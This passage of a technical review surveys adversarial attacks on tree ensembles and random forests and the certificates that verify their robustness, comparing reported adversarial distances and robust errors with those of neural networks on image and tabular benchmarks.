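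The smoothed-gradient attack was tested on random forests, with each feature allowed to move by up to 20 percentile points of its training distribution. On a dataset of adult salaries, the attack lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 7.1%, while random changes of the same size lowered it only to 43.7%. Two attacks that use only the model's outputs did about as well. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, lowered accuracy to 7.6%, and NES, which estimates gradients from random samples, lowered it to 7.2%. On German credit data, GenAttack was slightly stronger than the smoothed-gradient attack. The smoothed gradient therefore works, but these results don't suggest that it finds many adversarial examples that other searches miss.

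### Reusing earlier searches

Evaluations usually attack thousands of inputs to the same model, and Cascioli and colleagues noticed that the successful changes tend to involve the same features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, and fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

Their method first attacks a few batches of 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. For later inputs, it fixes all but the frequently changed features and removes the branches that the input can then no longer reach. The pruned ensemble is faster to search. Any adversarial example found for it also works on the full ensemble, because the example never reaches the removed branches. If the search finds none, changing one of the fixed features might still produce one. A mixed version therefore repeats the search on the full ensemble whenever the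 quick search fails.

Pruning alone made exact search on boosted trees 2.4 to 6.6 times as fast across ten datasets, and the mixed version made it 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast. Across all the experiments, pruning alone missed an adversarial example for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% at worst.

Cascioli and colleagues also applied the idea to Veritas, a heuristic search that Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Veritas builds a combination of compatible leaves one tree at a time, guided by an estimate of the best score the combination can still reach. Without pruning, it processed 10,000 digit images on a boosted model in 1.1 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for exact search. Veritas was faster partly because it looked for any adversarial example within a fixed distance of the original image, while the exact program minimised that distance.

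### Gradient masking

Some proposed defences give neural networks the same problem by adding a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the input. Standard attacks then fail, so the network appears robust. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many such defences can be broken. One of their techniques runs the network unchanged but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Castiglione and colleagues use sigmoids for the same purpose in trees. Andriushchenko and Hein note that attacks without gradients often break defences that rely on gradient masking.

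Testing a decision tree poses the same problem as testing a model designed to hide its gradients. The lack of a usable gradient blocks attacks that need one but does not remove any adversarial examples, as the results of ZOO and Square Attack on the phishing detector showed, so ruling them out requires a certificate.

### Adding up the worst leaves

The simplest certificate treats each tree separately. As before, let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let F be the sum of the trees f₁ to f_T. For any allowed change δ, the contribution of tree t to the correct class is at least the lowest contribution that any allowed change can produce:

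y fₜ(x + δ) ≥ min y fₜ(x + δ′), over all allowed δ′.

Adding these inequalities for all trees gives

yF(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min y fₜ(x + δ′).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on δ, so it is a lower bound for every allowed change. If it is positive, no allowed change can flip the decision. Each minimum is the worst value among the leaves that the altered input can reach. Under L-infinity, a leaf is reachable if, for every feature k, its interval overlaps the range from xₖ − ε to xₖ + ε. The calculation takes one pass through the model's leaves.

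As in the two-tree example, the bound can be too pessimistic because attacking different trees may require incompatible changes to the input. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that have one vote each. The trees test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The input has a value of 11, and an attacker may change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 9 flips the first tree's vote and raising it to 13 flips the second's, but no single value flips both, and the third tree's threshold is out of reach. The correct class therefore always keeps at least two of the three votes, a lead of +1. The worst-leaf sum counts both flips, giving −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it can't certify the input.

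A negative sum doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists. Andriushchenko and Hein found the bound quite tight in practice for models they had trained to minimise it.

### Merging trees into groups

Chen and colleagues tighten the bound in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* by removing impossible combinations of leaves. They build a graph with one vertex for each leaf that the altered input can reach, and they connect two leaves from different trees if some input can reach both. A clique, which is a set of vertices all connected to one another, corresponds to a possible output of the ensemble if it contains one leaf from every tree.

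When each split tests a single feature, checking pairs of leaves is enough to show that a whole set of leaves has an input in common. Each leaf is a box that covers an interval on each feature. If every pair of leaves overlaps, their intervals on each feature all share a common stretch, so the boxes share a common region.

Listing every complete clique would give the exact answer, but there can be exponentially many. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the trees into small groups and list the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a vertex of a new graph, with the sum of its leaf values as its value and the intersection of its leaves' boxes as its box. The algorithm can then merge the groups into larger ones and repeat. At any stage, adding the worst vertex value from each group gives a valid bound. Without merging, this bound is the sum of each tree's worst leaf value, and each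 level of merging either tightens it or leaves it unchanged.

Merging the first two trees in the voting example removes the combination in which both are wrong, because that would require a value both below 10 and above 12. The worst remaining combination has one right vote and one wrong vote, which sum to 0. Adding the third tree's vote gives a bound of +1, which certifies the input.

Repeating the test at different budgets gives a lower bound on the adversarial distance. Ten steps of binary search narrow the range containing the largest budget the test can certify to about a thousandth of its starting width. How far that budget falls below the true distance depends on how far the merging goes.

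### Keeping thresholds apart

Calzavara and colleagues propose training ensembles in which the conflict between trees can't arise. They call an ensemble "large-spread" for a budget k if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. No feature value can then be within k of two such thresholds, so an attacker can use each feature against at most one tree, and changes that fool different trees never interfere. In the voting example, the budget requires a gap of more than 4, so the thresholds 10 and 12 fail the condition, while 12 and 17 satisfy it.

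Verification is simple if each tree has one vote. The algorithm finds the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and checks whether the attacker can combine enough of the smallest changes to win a majority without exceeding the allowed perturbation. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes time proportional to N + m log m under every norm in the study.

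Boosted trees are harder to verify because their votes have different weights, so a small change to the input may gain the attacker little while a larger one gains a lot. Under L-infinity, the attacker can push every tree into its worst reachable leaf at the same time, so the sum of the worst leaves is exact. Under L0, L1 and L2, the changes needed for different trees share one perturbation budget, which is why the problem stays NP-hard. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* offers an algorithm for these norms that is efficient in practice, and reports speedups of up to two orders of magnitude over existing methods for standard boosted ensembles.

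Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary forest and then prune it until the condition holds. The condition becomes more restrictive as the budget grows. If features range from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.01, up to 50 trees can test the same feature. At 0.3, a common budget for digit images, only two can.

### How long exact verification takes

Gerlach and colleagues measured how long exact verification takes on six small or medium-sized tabular datasets. They solved the mixed-integer program with the open-source solver SCIP on a single processor core. For random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, the time grew exponentially, or as a large power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little effect on the budget needed to fool a fixed share of inputs. Verifying a forest with a tenth of the trees could therefore estimate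 that budget 10 to more than 1,000 times as fast.

A second experiment compared eight training methods after tuning each one. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Boosted trees were about ten times as fast to verify as ordinary forests. The two most efficient methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. This can slow tuning, which may require verifying every candidate model.

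Cascioli and colleagues also found an advantage for boosted trees. Exact search on 10,000 forest-cover records took 7.7 minutes for a boosted model and 5.6 hours for a random forest. But Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on handwritten digits, where an exact L2 search took 32.5 seconds per image for a boosted model and 4.6 seconds for a forest. The models in these studies differ in size, depth and number of classes. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the number and depth of trees separately for each method and acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference comes from those choices. The advantage of boosted trees may therefore come from the particular models more than from boosting itself.

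## How small are the adversarial distances of ordinary forests and boosted trees?

In ordinarily trained ensembles, the average exact distance to the nearest adversarial example varies from about a third of a feature's range to less than a thousandth of it. Distances in this section are in the L-infinity norm unless stated otherwise.

Gerlach and colleagues found the budgets that flip about 10% of a random forest's correct decisions by tuning each forest for accuracy and running exact search on the test inputs. They did this ten times per dataset. In a separate experiment, they applied those budgets to forests and boosted trees that used ordinary training but had settings tuned for both accuracy and robustness. The last two columns give the median accuracy before and after the worst allowed change.

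| Dataset | Budget (mean ± standard deviation) | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73% → 70% | 69% → 66% |
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97% → 86% | 93% → 84% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92% → 83% | 85% → 80% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58% → 41% | 56% → 45% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85% → 84% | 81% → 81% |
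| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 | 77% → 10% | 76% → 3% |

The fraud results look inconsistent, because a budget chosen to flip a tenth of the correct decisions flipped most of them in the second experiment. Many records may share a value right next to a split threshold. Their decisions would then all flip at nearly the same budget, so no budget would flip exactly a tenth of them. The very small standard deviation fits this explanation, but Gerlach and colleagues don't discuss it.

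### What the budgets mean in ordinary units

Converting these budgets to the features' original units requires knowing how each feature was scaled, which Gerlach and colleagues don't state for numerical features. They probably did scale them. The Adult dataset consists of whole numbers, so most thresholds between neighbouring values are half a unit from either one, and a change of 0.0033 in the original units would rarely cross them.

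In most of this literature, each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying the budget by a feature's original range gives the allowed change in its original units. Alcohol content in the wine data ranges from about 11.0% to 14.8%, so a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.19 percentage points. That change would be hard to notice, although the attacker may also change every other chemical measurement by up to 5% of its range.

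Ages in the Adult data run from 17 to 90, so a change of 0.0033 corresponds to about three months. Since ages are in whole years, this usually isn't enough to cross a threshold. Capital gains run up to $99,999, so the same change corresponds to $330. If the scaling assumption is right, the flipped decisions probably depend mostly on finely graded features such as capital gains.

### Average distances

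In 2019, Chen and colleagues published exact average adversarial distances for boosted trees, using features between 0 and 1 and only correctly classified inputs. The average was 0.064 for distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, 0.047 for predicting diabetes, and 0.034 for recognising RNA that doesn't code for proteins (the cod-rna dataset). On the digit images, 0.064 is about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.

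For their larger models, Chen and colleagues had only upper bounds from attacks, because their exact search either ran out of time or couldn't handle more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues later computed exact distances for boosted models of the same size. On web spam, the exact average was 0.0008, 30 times smaller than the earlier bound of 0.024. On all ten digits, it was 0.014, or less than four brightness steps, compared with a bound of 0.072. The averages cover different test inputs, but that can hardly explain such large gaps.

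The exact averages from Zhang and colleagues, again with features between 0 and 1, are:

| Dataset | Features | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.222 | 0.332 |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 784 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| Contest data (ijcnn1) | 22 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 784 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
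| Clothing images | 784 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Particle physics | 28 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

The forests have larger distances on seven of the nine datasets, but this doesn't show that averaging trees is safer than boosting them, because many of the forests were also less accurate. On forest cover type, for example, the forest reached 74.5% accuracy, while Chen and colleagues report 87.7% for the same number of boosted trees of the same depth. A model that misses finer distinctions may have fewer decision boundaries near its inputs.

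Distances are also small in the other norms. On all ten digits, the boosted model's average L1 distance was 0.207, so changes totaling about 53 brightness steps across a 784-pixel image were enough, on average, to change the predicted digit.

### Robust error at a fixed budget

Andriushchenko and Hein instead fixed a maximum perturbation size for each task and computed the exact robust test error. All features again lie between 0 and 1. They tested boosted stumps and boosted trees of depth 4.

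| Task | Budget | Test error, trees | Robust test error, trees | Robust test error, stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
| Non-coding RNA (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
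| Traffic sign: 100 limit or roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Traffic sign: 30 or 70 limit | 8/255 | 14.2% | 31.4% | 53.7% |

The robust errors of 89.6% for handwritten 2s and 6s and 6.0% for the easier traffic-sign task were measured at different budgets, so they don't show that trees are safer on traffic signs. The digit budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the traffic-sign budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. It is also nearly five times the average adversarial distance of 0.064 that Chen and colleagues found for the digit task, so a high robust error is expected. At a budget of 0.031, many of the digits might still be classified correctly under attack.

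The two traffic-sign tasks are easier to compare because they use the same budget, scaling and type of image. The additional error beyond the ordinary test error is about 5 percentage points for 100-limit and roadworks signs and 17 for 30-limit and 70-limit signs. The 30-limit and 70-limit signs look much more alike, and the model confuses them more often even without an attacker.

Average adversarial distances also measure something different from Gerlach and colleagues' budgets. A budget that flips 10% of correct decisions depends on the most fragile tenth of the inputs, whereas a few inputs with very large distances can raise an average. Two figures are comparable only if they use the same data, scaling, norm and summary statistic, and both are exact or come from equally strong attacks.

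### Do deeper trees or larger ensembles have smaller distances?

Gerlach and colleagues varied the depth of the trees in their forests from 3 to 9. On the Adult, German credit and fraud data, attacks tended to need a smaller budget to flip the same share of predictions when the trees were deeper. The researchers found no clear pattern on the small ionosphere dataset and suggest that shallow trees may already learn enough there, so further splits add little.

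But shallow trees are not necessarily robust. Andriushchenko and Hein found that boosted stumps had a higher robust error than boosted trees of depth 4 on six of the eight tasks. On the 30 and 70 speed limit signs, the error was 53.7% for stumps and 31.4% for the deeper trees. On digit images, Chen and colleagues found that making ordinary boosted trees shallower didn't bring them close to the robustness of specially trained trees. Both studies tested boosting, so depth may affect forests differently. Boosting can also make up for shallow trees by adding more of them, and Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 300 stumps but only 150 trees of depth 4.

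The number of trees has no consistent effect. Gerlach and colleagues tested forests of 5 to 125 trees and saw little change once a forest had enough trees. On the diabetes dataset, Chen and colleagues found exact average distances of 0.060 for a single tree, 0.047 for 20 boosted trees and 0.072 for a forest of 60 trees, all with a depth of 5. The forest's average distance was only a fifth larger than the single tree's.

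Chen and colleagues measured a boosted model at different stages of training. On handwritten digits, the average adversarial distance rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200. On forest cover type, it fell from 0.066 to 0.055. Both trends rely on upper bounds found by an attack. The exact average for a digit model with 200 trees is only 0.014, so part of the apparent gain on digits may come from the attack becoming less effective as the model grows.

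### When a small distance reflects overlapping classes

If patients with nearly identical records differ in whether they have diabetes, an accurate classifier has to place a boundary close to them. When two inputs with different correct labels are a distance r apart, a classifier can give the point midway between them only one label, so at least one of the inputs is either already misclassified or within r/2 of a wrong decision. This holds for every classifier, so a small adversarial distance doesn't by itself show that a tree ensemble has learned the task badly.

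If no accurate model can withstand a perturbation budget, we learn little about trees when they fail under it. Chen and colleagues had used a budget of 0.2 in their robust training for both diabetes and cod-rna. Andriushchenko and Hein lowered it to 0.05 for diabetes and 0.025 for cod-rna so that robust classifiers could still achieve a test error comparable to that of ordinary ones.

One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested searches only regions of the input space that contain training examples of another class. The distance it finds indicates roughly how far away such examples are, so it can serve as a rough check for overlap between classes. For boosted trees on the diabetes dataset, the average distance was 0.113, about twice the exact adversarial distance of 0.056. The model's boundary is therefore about halfway to the nearest region with known examples of the other class,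 which is little evidence that the model is more fragile than it has to be.

The same comparison gives a very different result for handwritten 2s and 6s. The nearest regions with training examples of the other digit were 0.963 away on average, almost the entire range from black to white, but the nearest adversarial examples were only 0.065 away. For web spam, the two distances were 0.051 and 0.0008. Overlap between the classes can't explain gaps this large, so they must come from where ordinary training places the boundaries.

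The particle physics results are harder to judge. Regions with examples of the other class were 0.099 away on average, 25 times the adversarial distance, which again suggests avoidable fragility. But Chen and colleagues' boosted model misclassified 24% of the test records, so the classes may overlap even where individual records are far apart. We also can't look at a slightly altered particle collision and see that its correct label hasn't changed, as we can with an image of a digit.

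### An intrusion detector that is hard to fool

Some ordinarily trained ensembles withstand large changes to their inputs. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked two models that detect malicious network traffic, a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic. On unaltered data, both models detected almost 100% of network attacks.

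Zaro allowed changes only to the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. The budgets apply to each feature's logarithm, scaled by its standard deviation. In raw units, a budget of ε allows 1 + |x| to be multiplied or divided by up to exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. For the median feature, this factor is 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.2, a value of 999 bytes could rise to about 1,900 or fall to about 525.

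A search that tried values on both sides of the models' split thresholds found few evasions. At ε = 0.2, the forest and XGBoost each still detected 99.7% of the altered attacks, and at ε = 0.5, the forest detected 99.3% and XGBoost 99.2%. Worst-case detection could be lower because such a search can miss evasions, but Zaro reports that an exact search confirmed the tree ensembles' scores.

Zaro's result contrasts with that of Rajhans and Khawarev, whose phishing detector was often fooled by Square Attack. Zaro's test makes evasion harder in several ways. The attacker can change only about half of the features and succeeds only by making malicious traffic look harmless. Zaro also set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless traffic triggers it. That threshold may be low enough that an altered attack has to lower its score a long way to escape detection.

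The random split into training and test data also helped the detectors, because it can put nearly identical records from one attack session in both sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, detection under adversarial attack was still 98.5% for the forest and 98.2% for XGBoost at budgets of up to 0.2, although this test left out the search designed for trees. Both models did much worse on types of attack that were missing from the training data. When Zaro left out one family at a time, the forest detected an average of 76.2% of the missing family and XGBoost 40.2%.

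## Are trees easier to fool than neural networks on images?

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers on handwritten digits, and the two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in all four norms. But the neural network was tiny, the distances reported for it were only estimates, and none of the seven models was trained to resist attack. Among models with such training, trees were competitive with many certified networks in 2019, but the best networks have since become much more robust than trees.

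### Seven models on handwritten 2s and 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits. They trained each model to tell 2s from 6s on 11,876 images and tested it on 1,990 others. They chose MNIST because its labels are reliable, each feature is a pixel that can change independently of the rest, and people can look at the altered images.

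| Model | Details | Test error | Search for the nearest adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | One weighted sum of pixels, few large weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | One weighted sum of pixels, weights more spread out | 1.5% | Exact |
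| Ensemble of linear classifiers | 30 weighted sums for each digit | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | Best effort |
| RBF support vector machine | Similarity to training images | 0.25% | Best effort |

The ensemble of linear classifiers compares its highest weighted sum for a 2 with its highest for a 6. The support vector machine computes a weighted sum of an image x's similarities to certain training images. The similarity to training image xᵢ is exp(−0.04‖x − xᵢ‖²), so it falls quickly with distance.

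On 1,990 images, an error rate of 0.20% means four mistakes and 0.25% means five. Apart from the two logistic regressions, the models are therefore almost equally accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain why some of them are easier to fool than others.

Kantchelian and colleagues took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and searched for the nearest adversarial example to each under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The boosted trees and the forest had the smallest distances in every norm, and the paper calls those under L1 and L2 "negligible". The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to fool, while the neural network and the ensemble of linear classifiers were about equal. The paper shows the distances as box plots without listing the medians, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

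The logistic regression with an L1 penalty was much easier to fool than the one with an L2 penalty. For a model with the score w·x + b, the cheapest change under L1 is to alter only the pixel with the largest weight. If that pixel has enough room to move, the L1 distance to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / maxₖ |wₖ|.

Kantchelian and colleagues attribute the result to the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero and concentrates the rest on a few pixels. Slightly altering a heavily weighted pixel can then change the score a lot.

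### How far the 2016 ranking can be trusted

For five of the models, an integer program found the true minimum distance. For the network and the support vector machine, the benchmark used a gradient search under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and a search that changed one pixel at a time under L0. These searches give only upper bounds on the distances, so the real gap between the trees and the network may be narrower than the measured one.

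The network's tanh units make it more plausible that the search missed nearer adversarial examples. Tanh flattens out at both ends, and its slope at an input of 3 is only about 0.01, so the gradient through three layers of these units can become very small even when an adversarial example is close. The benchmark doesn't show how often this happened.

Comparing the trees with the ensemble of linear classifiers avoids this problem, because the distances for both are exact. The linear ensemble also made as few test errors as the forest, so this comparison is the best evidence in the benchmark that these trees were unusually easy to fool. It also indirectly supports the result for the network, whose estimated distances were close to the linear ensemble's exact ones. The trees would be harder to fool than the network only if the search had overestimated the network's distances by most of the gap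 between the linear ensemble and the trees.

Even if the ranking is right, it is weak evidence about the networks people use for images. The network tested had about 53,000 weights, and each unit in its first layer connected to every pixel instead of using convolutional filters, as most image networks do. The benchmark also included only one trained model of each kind, so we can't tell from it how much the distances vary between training runs.

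Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings to minimize its error on the test set, and took the 100 images for the attacks from the same set. This makes the error rates slightly too low. It probably doesn't explain the ranking, because all seven models had the same advantage. But they chose the settings for accuracy alone, and other settings might have made the models more robust at nearly the same accuracy.

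Telling two digits apart is also an easy task. The exact distances from Zhang and colleagues showed that boosted trees are much easier to fool on all ten digits than on 2s and 6s. Networks may lose robustness on harder tasks too, and we can't tell from the 2016 benchmark which kind of model loses more.

Larger networks need special training to resist attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a convolutional network to copy the outputs of a robust one, using only unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The copy classified 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If a budget is large enough to defeat both trees and networks almost completely, we can't use robust accuracy to judge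 which is easier to fool. We have to compare adversarial distances or use a smaller budget.

### Robust trees and certified networks in 2019

Training can matter more than the choice of model. On the same two digits, Andriushchenko and Hein cut the robust test error of boosted trees from 89.6% to 3.8% at a budget of 0.3 by accounting for the worst allowed changes during training. They then compared robust trees with convolutional networks on three image datasets. They used images because research on robust networks had no established tabular benchmarks.

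The networks all came with certificates and were taken from 2018 and 2019 papers with Wong, Xiao, Croce, Dvijotham and Gowal as first authors. To handle ten classes, Andriushchenko and Hein trained a separate boosted model for each class against the other nine. They allowed trees up to depth 30 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and up to depth 4 on CIFAR-10. They also added training images shifted by one pixel.

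The table gives a range for the networks' robust test error. The lower bound is the error measured under attack, and the upper bound is the share of images without a certificate. For the trees, the two bounds are equal.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Model | Test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% |
| | Network, Gowal | 1.66% | 6.12–8.05% |
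| | Network, Xiao | 2.67% | 7.95–19.32% |
| | Network, Wong | 13.52% | 26.16–26.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% |
| | Network, Croce | 14.50% | 26.60–30.70% |
| | Network, Wong | 21.73% | 31.63–34.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| | Network, Gowal | 50.51% | 65.23–67.96% |
| | Network, Dvijotham | 59.38% | 67.68–70.79% |
| | Network, Xiao | 59.55% | 73.22–79.73% |
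| | Network, Wong | 71.33% | at most 78.22% |

Andriushchenko and Hein rank the models by the upper bounds, which puts the trees second on MNIST, first on Fashion-MNIST and third on CIFAR-10. Judging by the ranges instead, Gowal's network is definitely more robust than the trees on MNIST, and Wong's is definitely less robust. Xiao's network could be either, because 12.46% lies inside its range. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees beat both networks even if we count only the errors that attacks found. On CIFAR-10, two networks are definitely better than the trees, and the order of the other two is uncertain.

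The upper bounds also make the trees look slightly more robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because Andriushchenko and Hein used exact search there. The search took 5.5 days on MNIST and 3.3 days on Fashion-MNIST. Their fast certificate, which adds up the worst leaf of each tree, took less than five seconds per dataset and gave upper bounds of 15.8% and 25.9%. Using those bounds instead would narrow the trees' lead but wouldn't change the ranking by upper bound.

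Andriushchenko and Hein saw the results mainly as a criticism of the networks. They thought training for certificates had restricted convolutional networks so heavily that, at large budgets, the networks were no better than trees that split on individual pixels.

### Certified and adversarially trained networks since 2019

Most certified networks still use the method behind Gowal's results, interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take under the budget and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes w·x + b and each input xₖ lies between lₖ and uₖ, its lowest possible value is

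b + Σₖ min(wₖlₖ, wₖuₖ).

The ranges can be much too wide because the method treats the inputs to each unit as independent. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The worst-leaf sum for trees has the same weakness. In both cases, the remedy is to train the model to make the bound tight.

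On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Melis and colleagues report a certified error of 6.0% for their best network, less than half of the trees' 12.46%. The network's error on unaltered images is 1.2%. Their method combines interval bounds with training on adversarial examples, but most of the gain since 2019 doesn't depend on that combination, since a newer implementation of interval bound propagation alone reaches 6.2%, compared with Gowal's 8.05%. Melis and colleagues didn't test Fashion-MNIST, so their results don't show whether networks have overtaken the trees there.

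How much progress has been made on CIFAR-10 depends on whether we require proof of robustness. In the next table, "error under attack" is a lower bound on the robust test error, and "certified error" is an upper bound. All figures are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Model | Test error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Andriushchenko and Hein | 58.5% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
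| Gowal's network | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Certified network, Melis and colleagues | 46.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| SortNet | 45.2% | not reported | 59.6% |
| Small adversarially trained network | 21.8% | 58.4% | 100% of 500 images |
| Most robust network on RobustBench | 6.4% | 24.7% | not reported |

SortNet's certificates come from its design, which ensures that no class score changes by more than ε when no pixel changes by more than ε. The correct class's lead over any other can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so a larger lead proves that the decision is safe. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) suggests that standard ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget of 8/255. At 2/255, the certified error of the best of these networks falls to about 35%. Andriushchenko and Hein give no tree result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

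The last two networks in the table had adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. This gives much better results under attack but hardly any certificates. A verifier with up to ten minutes per image couldn't certify the small network, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, on any of the first 500 test images, although attacks failed on 41.6% of the full test set.

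Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, dating from 2018 to 2024, on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with a fixed set of four attacks. Their average error under attack was 46.6%, and the lowest was 24.7%. The network with the lowest error also classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 41.5% for the trees.

The best networks are almost certainly more robust than these trees on CIFAR-10. An untested attack could still find more errors in the best network, but to bring it down to the trees' level, the attack would have to succeed on about two thirds of the images on which the four existing attacks failed. It's very unlikely that they missed so many. The networks' advantage is smaller if a user needs a proof for each image, with a certified error of 59.6% for SortNet and 74.7% for the trees. All of these comparisons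 are between newer networks and trees from 2019, and newer tree methods might close part of the gap.

### What trees that test single pixels can show

More than three quarters of the trees' robust error on CIFAR-10 is ordinary error. They misclassify 58.5% of the images before anyone alters them, and the worst allowed changes add another 16 percentage points. The trees do badly mainly because the brightness of individual pixels is a poor basis for recognising photographs. A cat can be anywhere in the picture and any colour, so no particular pixel has to be bright or dark.

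MNIST suits trees much better. Andriushchenko and Hein note that more than 80% of its pixels have a value of exactly 0 or 1. If a tree splits at 0.5, a change of up to 0.3 can't move any of those pixels across the threshold. We therefore can't predict from good robust accuracy on MNIST how well trees would do on images with many intermediate shades.

Some traffic signs are easy for trees to classify for a different reason. Andriushchenko and Hein found that boosted trees could tell a 100 speed limit sign from a roadworks sign with a test error below 1% by relying on a few pixels that happened to separate the two. They say that shifting the images by several pixels would ruin the trees' accuracy, because trees on raw pixels have no built-in way to recognise a shape that has moved. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so they cope better with such shifts.

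An L-infinity certificate does not protect against small shifts of the image. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which far exceeds a budget of 8/255 even though the image looks almost the same. A tree ensemble can therefore have a low certified error and still fail when the camera moves slightly.

Trees on raw pixels are still a useful baseline. If a certified convolutional network can't beat them, its training has probably sacrificed much of the advantage of convolution. The 2016 benchmark also shows that a model can be very easy to fool without using deep learning, and Kantchelian and colleagues used it to argue against the linear explanation. But we can't tell from either comparison whether trees are inherently easier to fool than networks, because each split in a tree tested a single raw pixel. Even the small network of 2016 could combine many pixels in each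 unit, and the convolutional networks could build features such as edges and shapes. To separate the effect of the trees from that of the pixels, an experiment would have to test both kinds of model on inputs whose individual features are already meaningful.

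## Which is easier to fool on tabular data, trees or neural networks?

Neither trees nor neural networks are consistently easier to fool on the tabular datasets researchers have tested. When an attacker used the same search method and had the same amount of money to spend on each model, accuracy fell by similar amounts for boosted trees and a neural network on two of three fraud datasets, and fell more for the network on the third. In a larger comparison with a different attack, a random forest and an XGBoost model always ranked between the most and least robust networks. But the trees in that comparison faced a weaker attack than the networks, so their robustness scores are probably too high.

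### What an attacker can change in a table

Pixels all have the same unit and can change independently, while the columns of a table can hold euros, months or card brands, and some depend on each other. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of limits on an attacker: which features can change, how high and low each can go, whether it takes whole numbers or categories, and which rules link it to other features. In credit data, for example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

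Changes can also cost money. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that cost is a better limit than distance. It makes little sense to ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the switch has a price. They give the attacker a budget of ε dollars and add up the prices of all changes:

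c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε.

An L-infinity budget has no such running total.

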